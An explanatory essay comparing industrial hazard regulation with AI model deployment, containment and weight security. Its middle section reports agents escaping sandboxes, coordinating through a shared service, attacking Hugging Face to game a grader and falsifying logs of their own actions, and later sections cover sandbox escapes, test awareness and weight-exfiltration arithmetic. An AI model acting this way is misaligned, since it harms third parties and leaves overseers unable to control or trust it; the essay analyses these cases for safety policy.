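# Hazards that leave the operator's control after AI model deployment

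## What industrial safety plans assume and how AI models are supplied

Companies that build AI models supply them in two main ways. Some keep a model on servers they control and let people use it over the internet, while others publish the model as a file that anyone may download. In both cases, harm can arise in places the company does not run, through people it has never met. The chemical industry offers a precedent, since the law requires each firm to write a safety plan for its own plant, much as AI companies now write plans for their own models. But a chemical safety plan covers a site where the hazard is supposed to stay, and it is far from clear how much of such a plan would work for a model that strangers can use, copy and alter.

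### The site-bound plan

The European rules on these plans grew out of an accident on 10 July 1976 at the ICMESA chemical factory near Seveso, in northern Italy. It contaminated large parts of the Brianza area and exposed thousands of people. Faster production and poorly managed procedures contributed to the accident (Eunews, 2026). In 1982 the European Community adopted a directive on major industrial accidents, named after Seveso. The current version, Seveso III, is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012).

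Seveso III applies to an "establishment", defined as "the whole location under the control of an operator" where dangerous substances are present. The operator is the firm that runs the site and has the legal duties for it. Before construction or operation begins, it must send the authorities its name, the full address of the site, the identity, quantity and physical form of the dangerous substances, and a description of what is nearby. It must also notify them before it significantly increases the quantity, changes the process or permanently closes the site.

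Tonnage decides which sites fall under the rules. For each substance or class of substances the European Parliament and Council set qualifying quantities, in most cases two. A site that reaches the first belongs to the lower tier and must have a written accident-prevention policy; a site that reaches the second belongs to the upper tier and owes a good deal more. What counts is the largest amount present, or likely to be present, at any one time. Operators cannot escape by spreading their stock over several chemicals, because the amounts of substances with the same type of hazard add up as fractions of their thresholds:

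q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Each q is the tonnage of one substance on the site, and each Q is that substance's threshold. A site with 15 tonnes of chlorine (upper threshold 25) and 80 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia (upper threshold 200) scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so it is in the upper tier, although neither chemical alone would have put it there.

An upper-tier operator must write a safety report, which first describes the site's location, weather, geology and water. It then gives an inventory, the ways a major accident could happen, the probability of each or the conditions under which it would occur, and maps of the areas an accident could reach. The operator also describes its barriers, which are equipment that prevents or limits a release, such as shut-off valves, catch pots, water sprays and vapour screens. Emergency plans cover both the site and the area outside it. A public authority examines the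 report and inspects the site, and the state must forbid the use of an establishment whose precautions are seriously deficient. A site-bound plan is a plan like this, for one fixed installation under one operator's control.

British and American rules are structured similarly. The UK regulations, which the Health and Safety Executive explains to operators in *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, implement all of Seveso III except land-use planning, which British planning law handles. The US Risk Management Program, set out in *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, puts its duties on the owner or operator of a "stationary source", roughly a group of buildings and equipment on adjoining land under common control. A US workplace rule, the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*,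 requires an employer whose process involves a threshold quantity of a listed chemical to analyse the hazards and revisit the analysis at least every five years.

In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed amending the requirements it had added to its Risk Management Program in 2024. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*, describes the proposal as rescinding or scaling back many of them and notes that it leaves the definition of a stationary source unchanged. The agency is reconsidering how much an operator must do at its site, but it has not proposed to stop regulating by site.

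Europe has tried the idea for a long time. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) lists 11,059 establishments in 2022, about 43% of them upper-tier, with many fuel depots and power generation sites as well as chemical works. The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) gives an average of under 22 major accidents a year from 2019 to 2022, or fewer than one a year for every 500 sites. This is a good record, but it doesn't show how many accidents the plans prevented.

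### What a chlorine store takes for granted

A site enters the lower tier when it holds 10 tonnes of chlorine and the upper tier at 25, so a water company that stores 30 tonnes must produce the full set of documents. Its notification gives one address and one responsible firm, and its inventory lists 30 tonnes, which an inspector can check against the tank. The accident scenarios begin at particular valves and pipes, and local wind data help to show which streets a cloud might reach. The safety barriers are fitted to the same equipment. The emergency plan identifies the person on site who starts the response and the authority that takes over beyond the fence, and town planners keep new housing at a distance. All of this depends on the chlorine having an address and a single holder.

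Seveso III's definition of a major accident includes serious danger outside the establishment, and the directive requires neighbouring sites to share information where an accident at one could worsen an accident at another. But even when a chlorine cloud crosses the site boundary, it comes from an identifiable tank and thins as it spreads, and the release ends once the tank is empty. Authorities sometimes excuse upper-tier sites from having an external emergency plan. The European Commission reports that the most common reason was that an accident's consequences would stay within the boundary or pose no risk to people or the environment.

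Chlorine can also leave a site through a sale. If the company sells a one-tonne drum, its own stock falls to 29 tonnes. While the drum is on the road, transport law applies instead of Seveso III, because the directive excludes transport outside the sites it covers. The American definition of a stationary source also excludes transport. Once the drum reaches the buyer, the directive applies again only if the buyer's stock is large enough. This arrangement is sensible for chlorine because one drum is far less dangerous than a full store, and the seller no longer has the tonne it sold.

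### Weights, and two ways to supply them

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mainly of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting the weights until the outputs are good. The weights are then stored in a file. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model without further help from the developer, though running a large model well takes expensive computers.

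With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or contracts for. The user sends a request to the server and receives only the model's answer. Because every request passes through the developer's system, the developer can keep records, suspend accounts or quickly replace the model. It can also add safeguards around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, in addition to any refusals it has trained into the model.

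An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. People run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used and filters run only if the user installs them. There are good reasons to publish the weights. Outside researchers can study the model's internals, a small firm can build on it without paying for each request, and a hospital can use it without sending patient records to another company.

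The hospital can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, for example to teach it the hospital's own record format. Somebody else might use the same technique to remove the model's refusals. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the data and computing used in the original training. Some developers also offer fine-tuning of hosted models, but they do it on servers where they can inspect the data and refuse the customer.

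### The safety framework

The closest equivalent AI developers have to a Seveso safety report is the safety framework, a developer's written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such risk management was still voluntary at the time of the report, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it law.

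AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds by capability rather than by tonnes. Developers test whether a model can do something dangerous and commit in advance to stronger safeguards if it can. Capability is much harder to measure than a quantity of chlorine. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected before release. An inspector who doubts the measurement of a tank can repeat it, but a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model's weights can no longer withhold them.

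### The four controls

A developer's options when it discovers a hazard late depend on how much control it has kept over the model. The four controls are deciding who has the model, seeing how people use it, changing it, and stopping it. The chlorine company has all four over its tank. The table compares the tank with a model that only the developer's staff use, and with models that are hosted, published or stolen.

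| Hazard | Decide who has it | See how people use it | Change it | Stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine tank on its site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal-only model | Yes, while security holds | Yes, if the developer monitors its own staff and systems | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted model | Yes for the weights; outsiders can use the model | Partly, through records of requests and answers | Yes, for every user at once | Yes, by closing accounts or the whole service |
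| Open-weight model | No | No, once it runs on other people's machines | Only by offering a new version, which holders may ignore | No |
| Stolen model | No, for the stolen copy | No | No | No |

The developer of a hosted model has firm control over the model file but much less over the model's outputs. It cannot tell a request's purpose from a record of the request, since a student and a poisoner can ask the same question about a toxin. Closing an account ends the conversation but does not take back an answer the user has already read.

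A developer can release an open-weight model under a licence that forbids harmful uses. The licence gives the developer a legal claim against people who can be identified and taken to court, but no way to switch the model off. Published and stolen models look nearly alike in the table, but a developer may not know that its model has been stolen, and the thief may keep the file secret, so that few people ever hold it. Anyone who wants a published model can obtain it, including researchers who would look for its flaws and report them.

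The operator may not know that a model's weights have been stolen, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place and working. A stock check would reveal the theft of a drum of chlorine, but it would find nothing missing after the weights were copied. The copy is as good as the original, and its holder can make more at almost no cost.

A developer cannot reverse the publication of a model. Deleting the file from its website does not affect copies that other people already hold, and any of them can post the file elsewhere. Published models become less popular when better ones appear, which limits the harm in practice, but the old files can still do everything they could at release.

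### Four ways to lose control

A developer can lose control of what its model does by four routes:

- **Misuse:** a user gets harmful help from a model through ordinary access, sometimes by means of a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should refuse.
- **Modification:** someone who holds a copy alters it, typically by fine-tuning, to add abilities or remove safeguards.
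- **Theft:** an intruder or an insider copies weights that the developer meant to keep.
- **Autonomous action:** a model that can operate software by itself acts outside the system its developer meant it to stay in.

Of these hazards, only theft has a close counterpart at a chlorine store, where a fence and a lock provide much of the protection. Misuse of a hosted model happens while the weights are where the safety plan says they should be, so even perfect physical security would not prevent it. A model could also leave the operator's systems in order to finish a task, a hazard that has no counterpart in chlorine storage.

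### Industrial hazards that travel

Industrial safety covers not only chemical sites but also products that can be hazardous after they are sold. Patients take medicines home, thousands of drivers may own cars with the same faulty brake, genetically modified seeds can grow and spread after a farmer sows them, and some chemicals with legitimate uses can also be made into bombs. Regulators cannot rely on a site boundary to contain these hazards, so they require permits before release, checks on buyers, monitoring after sale, and recalls of products that prove dangerous. These measures fit the situation of a developer whose model is already in other people's hands more closely than site safety plans do, but they were designed for products that, unlike models, cannot be copied almost instantly. Even seeds take a season to reproduce.

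Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, needs both rules for the sites that store it and rules for its sale. Seveso III lists it four times, with lower-tier thresholds from 10 tonnes for material that fails its specifications to 5,000 tonnes for certain compound fertilisers. A depot that stores it in bulk needs a plan specific to its site. A few bags in a van fall far below those thresholds but can still be used in a bomb, so the seller has to ask who is buying.

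## Containment of a hazardous model inside the developer's systems

While a developer is building and testing a model, the weights are stored on its own computers and only its staff can run them. This is the stage when an AI company is most like a chemical site and a dangerous model should be easiest to contain. Chemical engineers use several layers of protection to contain a hazard because they expect any one layer to fail sometimes.

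### Layers around a tank

The first layer of containment at a chlorine store is the primary vessel, which is the tank with its pipes and valves. Secondary containment catches whatever escapes from the vessel. For a petrol tank, this is usually a bund, a wall that holds spilled liquid, and British operators commonly make it large enough for 110% of the tank's contents. A bund is less effective for chlorine, which boils at −34 °C and would soon drift over the wall as gas. Operators can instead keep the tank in a closed building and pass the air through a scrubber, which absorbs the chlorine in caustic soda.

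Gas detectors are the next layer, since an unnoticed leak will eventually overwhelm the scrubber. When they detect a leak, valves on either side close to isolate it, so the site loses only the contents of one pipe.

### Why the layers must be independent

Suppose that a high-level alarm on a tank fails once in every 100 demands, a demand being an occasion when the device has to work. An automatic valve that stops the inflow also fails once in 100. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, both devices will fail together once in 10,000 demands:

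1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Two rather ordinary devices can give very good protection in this way. But suppose the alarm and the valve both take their reading from one gauge. When the gauge sticks, neither works, and the second device has added almost nothing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They often estimate its effect by assuming that a share β of each device's failures has a cause that disables the other one too. If each device fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

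βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both devices fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. A shared cause behind only a tenth of each device's failures makes this probability about eleven times higher than simple multiplication would give. Adding a third device with the same weakness would only improve the figure to about 1 in 1,000, whereas three independent devices would reach one in a million.

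In December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, stuck during filling. Three alarms, set at successively higher levels, all depended on that gauge, so none of them sounded. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but staff had left it inoperable. The petrol overflowed and its vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The retaining walls around the tanks then leaked fuel and firefighting water into the ground.

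### The same layers around a model

Developers often test a model as an agent that operates a computer by itself, writing and running code over many steps. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. If a program gets out of the sandbox, network restrictions should still keep it from reaching the internet and the developer's other machines. To detect problems, the developer can monitor network traffic and have a second model read the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text the agent produces as it works through a problem. To isolate the agent, the developer can stop the run, cut connections and, in a serious case, block access to the model's weights.

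The comparison with chlorine fails because an agent can search for flaws in its containment. Chlorine presses on the whole tank and gets out if some part happens to be weak. An agent that is stuck on a task can inspect its surroundings, try one route after another and build on whatever works. A failure rate of 1 in 100 based on experience with worn seals and stuck gauges is a poor guide to this risk, because an agent may find a flaw within hours that ten years of ordinary use never exposed.

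The risk of escape also grows with the number of runs. If each run of an agent had a 1-in-10,000 chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 independent runs would be about 63%. If agents can communicate, one that finds a way out can share it with the others.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of work, to measure the models' full abilities. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also supplies to customers, and a research model for internal use only. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

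The agents got out of their sandboxes by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a shared service that supplied the sandboxes with software and had its own internet connection. They also used this service as a message board. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

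Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy. METR concluded that they seemed more interested in how the automatic grader worked, because they wanted to pass off a false solution as a real one. On either account, the agents broke into another company's systems to do well on a test, which did not require any wish to escape or cause damage.

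The attack was also pointless. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already worked out the answer the grader required, and continued because they believed the grader would check how they had obtained it. The grader made no such check. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised and withdrew, but METR found that more than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in.

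Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The agents also broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, and stored files in the account of someone at another firm, which OpenAI does not name. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

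### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incidents |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
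| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the shared service | They took the service offline, fixed the flaws they knew of and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe |
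| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first warning and the discovery of what the agents had done. Meanwhile, Hugging Face had independently detected the intrusion with the help of AI tools and published its account without knowing whose agents were responsible. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the staff used an open-weight model on their own machines.

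OpenAI's detection layer worked better than this history might suggest. The June alarm went off two weeks before the attack, and staff correctly identified the test that had caused it. Isolation failed because the people who could have stopped the run decided to let it continue. The July repair failed because responders closed the route they had found, but the agents had found another by 8 July, a problem that would seldom arise with a chemical leak.

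The shared service was a common cause of failure in the engineering sense. OpenAI relied on it to give agents software without giving them internet access, and it also stood between agents that were supposed to work separately. Once the agents could misuse it, both separations failed together. The ordinary network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but they were of little use while the service offered a way round them. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors might have caught the behaviour sooner, but the company was not running them on these tests.

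### Loss of control before release

METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the internal research model. OpenAI had never intended to release that model, and only a few staff used it. A developer can therefore lose control of a model it has not deployed, and a safety plan that took effect only at release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage in this attack.

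Of the four controls, OpenAI still had three, since it could decide who held this model, change it and stop it, but it did not see what the model was doing. The agents could act on other companies' servers, but the model ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop the activity by ending the runs. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with this family of models and locked down the weights. Six days later it had to shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked, which suggests that even an internal inventory of models can be incomplete. If the agents had copied the weights to an outside server, shutting down OpenAI's own machines would not have been enough, and OpenAI would have been in much the same position as a developer whose weights an outsider had stolen.

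### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main engineering conclusion was that prevention, detection and mitigation each need several independent controls, a principle familiar in chemical plants. It removed the shared service from this research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes, with one layer of network isolation around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster. It also began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

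OpenAI also now expects staff to pause a run after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The 27 June test had continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, much as engineers choose a valve that closes if it loses power. It still depends on someone responding to the alert, although OpenAI is working on systems that would stop a run automatically if nobody does.

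OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods knowing about the incident, so detecting it would be a weaker test than detecting an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. An alert would also have had to lead to a decision, and the June alert did not.

Besides containing its models, OpenAI is training them to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. In experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers' versions use. This reduction might not be enough by itself. If one agent in 2,000 still misbehaved, a test with 20,000 agents would include ten that did. Researchers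 cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. When it published its findings on 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

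### What outside investigators could not establish

The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They and the company agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI limited the period to between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May and the later attack on its own cluster. The researchers' remit also did not include judging how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. They could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers.

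The investigation left some questions open. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions. All the cases they found were small and obvious experiments, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. They also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

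Jackson and Ford (2026) objected in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company that built the model had chosen both the investigators and what they saw. METR describes the cooperation more favourably. It says OpenAI invited the team back twice, supplied much fuller data and, apart from passages marked in the text, redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The team took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The objection still seems right to me as a point about institutions, since a Seveso inspector does not need the operator's invitation.

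METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

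### Testing whether a model will leave

A developer can also measure how readily a model leaves its sandbox when it has the chance. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it introduced in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable, but without some of Fable's safeguards and with access limited to approved organisations.

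Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic found a lower tendency to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests. Such tests show how a model behaves in the sandbox the testers built. They do not give the probability that the model could break out of a different one, and they cannot substitute for the 1-in-100 figure in an engineer's calculation.

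An outside partner testing an earlier version, Mythos 5.1, saw the model exploit a flaw to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In those cases the model was trying to complete the user's task, as the agents at OpenAI had been.

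Testing is also difficult because models can often tell when they are being tested. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. It did so most in scenarios relevant to loss of control, such as resisting shutdown. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the result understates how often it would leave a sandbox in ordinary use, and the size of the error can't be measured from the test alone.

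## Security plans against theft of hazardous materials and of model weights

Thieves can steal a model's weights even if the developer keeps its agents inside their sandboxes. Chemical safety plans offer limited guidance on theft because few people would try to steal chlorine. Regulators worry much more about theft of radioactive material. A pocket-sized capsule can kill the person who carries it, and terrorists could use explosives to scatter its contents over a city.

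### Radioactive sources

Hospitals use radioactive sources, usually sealed metal capsules, to treat cancer, and construction firms use them to check the inside of welds. The United States has about 80,000 quantities of radioactive material large enough to need special protection, according to *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal nuclear regulator.

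The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2 Quantities of Radioactive Material*, cover 16 materials. The categories are based on activity, measured in terabecquerels. One terabecquerel is a trillion atoms decaying per second. Cobalt-60 enters category 2 at 0.3 terabecquerels and the stricter category 1 at 30. The other 15 materials have different thresholds, but the category 1 threshold is always 100 times the category 2 threshold.

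Companies divide the quantity of each radioactive material by its threshold and add up the results, as chemical sites do under Seveso III, but they count together only materials that a thief could reach by breaking through a single barrier. Suppose a firm has 0.4 terabecquerels of iridium-192 (category 2 threshold 0.8) and 0.15 of cobalt-60 (threshold 0.3). The rules apply if both are in one locked room, because the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but not if they are behind separate barriers.

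People may work alone with the material only if their job requires it and they have passed a background investigation. The company sends their fingerprints to the FBI, confirms their identity and education, checks their last seven years of employment, and speaks to references, including, if possible, some the applicant did not suggest. When someone no longer needs access, the company must remove their name from its access list within seven working days.

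The company must also write a security plan for its own premises that lets it detect, assess and respond to intruders without delay. It must monitor the secure area continuously. If someone enters without permission, staff must immediately work out whether this is a theft and, if so, call for armed police. For category 1 material, an alarm, a monitored camera or a guard must immediately detect any attempt to remove the material, while for category 2 a weekly check that the source is still there is enough. Backup communications must not be open to the same failures as the main system, in line with the engineers' rule that layers of protection should be independent.

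After a theft or an attempt, the company must tell the police immediately and the NRC within four hours. If a category 1 shipment goes missing, the company must report it within one hour. It must also submit a written report within 30 days, which for a shipment covers where the material has probably gone and what the company is doing to get it back. The NRC can inspect the premises and records and ask a court for penalties, and a wilful violation can be a crime.

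In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to drop the weekly check and the reinvestigation of staff every ten years. It argues that people who use a portable source every day would soon notice its absence, and that no reinvestigation since 2013 has led a company to withdraw anyone's access. The second argument is weakened by the possibility that the prospect of reinvestigation deters people whom it would have caught. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

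### The design basis threat

Nuclear power plants and sites that hold material for nuclear bombs have to prepare for much more dangerous attackers. Since 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has described these attackers in a design basis threat. *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* defines the term as the adversary a site must defend against "with high assurance".

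*Purpose and scope*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes the attackers a site must plan for but does not specify how many there are. They have military training and are willing to die. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, may come through several entrances at once, and have help from an employee who passes them information or disables alarms. The site must also plan for vehicle bombs, boat bombs and cyber attacks. One version of the threat covers sabotage, and another, nearly identical, covers theft of the plutonium or enriched uranium needed for a bomb.

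The design basis threat specifies the attacker that a site must defend against. Without it, a site manager might plan for a weak one. It also limits what the owner is responsible for. Under a separate US rule, the owner of a nuclear plant does not have to design it to withstand an attack by an enemy state, because defending against such attacks is the government's job.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) describes a plan to replace many detailed security rules with performance standards, which specify what a site's defences must achieve and let the owner decide how. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that owners could use this freedom to weaken their defences and save money. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists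 the final version of the new requirements for January 2027.

### Chemicals on the road and at the plant

When a chlorine company sells a one-tonne drum, site rules no longer apply to it, but in the United States a security plan must still cover its transport. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Security Plans* requires one for any quantity of a substance that is poisonous to inhale. For ammonium nitrate, a plan is required only when a single bulk container holds more than 3,000 kilograms, so a few bags in a van do not need one.

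The shipper or carrier assesses the risks itself, without an official description of the attacker. It must verify the information job applicants provide, keep unauthorised people away from the cargo and protect the cargo in transit. The plan identifies the responsible senior manager by job title, and the company reviews the plan every year. Railways that carry the most dangerous cargoes must also compare possible routes and choose the practicable one with the lowest overall risk.

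The main American programme against theft and terrorism at chemical plants was the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). Companies reported their holdings of listed chemicals to CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency. CISA sorted the high-risk sites into four tiers, required each site to have a security plan matching its tier, and inspected the sites.

The law behind CFATS expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), an attempt to bring the bill before the Senate failed two days before the deadline. Four months later, Murray wrote for CISA in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no compulsory chemical security programme for the first time in 15 years.

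According to CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, the agency can no longer inspect sites or make them report chemicals. It also cannot enforce the plans that companies have already written. It offers voluntary help through its ChemLock programme. Some companies have presumably kept their fences, cameras and staff checks, but the government can no longer find out which ones.

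### Five security levels for weights

Most of these programmes follow a similar order, in which the regulator grades the material, someone defines the attacker to guard against, the holder sets protection to match, officials inspect it, and the holder reports any loss. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, proposed a similar scheme for model weights, with five levels each named for the strongest attacker that the developer should be able to stop.

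| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | State hackers in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the weights are a top priority |

Level 3 in the report covers operations by about ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million. Level 5 covers operations by about 1,000 experts working for several years with a budget of about $1 billion.

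The report also identifies 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive helped write the report. An attacker needs only one method, so a developer with excellent network security could still fail level 3 if a single unhappy employee could steal the weights.

RAND's scale grades the defences, so the developer still has to decide which level a given model needs. Measuring a radioactive source's activity shows how much protection it needs, but the level for a model depends on tests of dangerous abilities. If those tests miss one, the developer may give the weights too little protection.

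### How well protected the weights are

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger security for its model weights. It described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The company aimed these measures mainly at criminals and other attackers without state backing.

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its security for models at least as capable as Opus 4 was not good enough, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The safeguards were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading developer could stop such attackers.

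On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal notes that the rating came from two unnamed sources and that Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither had fully reached level 3.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair criticism of the exact score, because an outside reviewer can find some weaknesses but cannot check whether an alarm works or who can open the weights file. An NRC inspector, by contrast, can ask to see both the radioactive source and the records. Anthropic's own report nevertheless supports the more important finding that a capable state could probably steal the weights.

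In the nuclear industry, the regulator describes the attacker that operators must plan for, and the government takes responsibility for enemy states. Anthropic decided for itself which attackers were out of scope, including those with perhaps the strongest reasons to want its models. No private company can reasonably be expected to defeat a billion-dollar intelligence operation alone, which is also a reason for governments to help. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI companies could do much more and that the law should require them to. Some AI laws now include security duties.

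*Securing AI from exfiltration*, in the newsletter multipliercg, reports that an SL5 Task Force is building prototypes and trying to turn level 5 into a standard companies could adopt. It adds that security teams at AI companies are trying not to slow development, and that most leading Chinese models have open weights, so there are no secret weights to protect.

### Limiting outbound data

The size of the weights gives the defender an advantage. An answer of 1,000 words takes up about 6 kilobytes, while the weights of a large model may take up a terabyte, or a trillion bytes. A developer can therefore limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to do this. Without such a limit, copying a 1-terabyte file over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes less than a day:

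8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

If a developer limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a 1-terabyte file of model weights takes 100 days. Half of the file is close to useless to a thief, because a model needs nearly all of its weights to work. This differs from a theft of explosives, where half of the stock can still explode.

A thief can cut the 100 days to 25 by rounding each weight from two bytes to half a byte, which reduces the file to a quarter of its size, usually with a modest loss of quality. If the limit applies to each server separately, a thief who controls 100 servers can take a different hundredth of the original file from each and finish in one day, so the developer has to limit the total across all servers.

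A tight limit on outbound data is difficult to set for a hosted model, which has to send out a lot of data to be useful. Ten gigabytes a day is enough for about 1.7 million answers of 1,000 words, and a popular service gives many more than that. A tight limit is easier to set on a research cluster, where staff can do most of their work without moving large files out.

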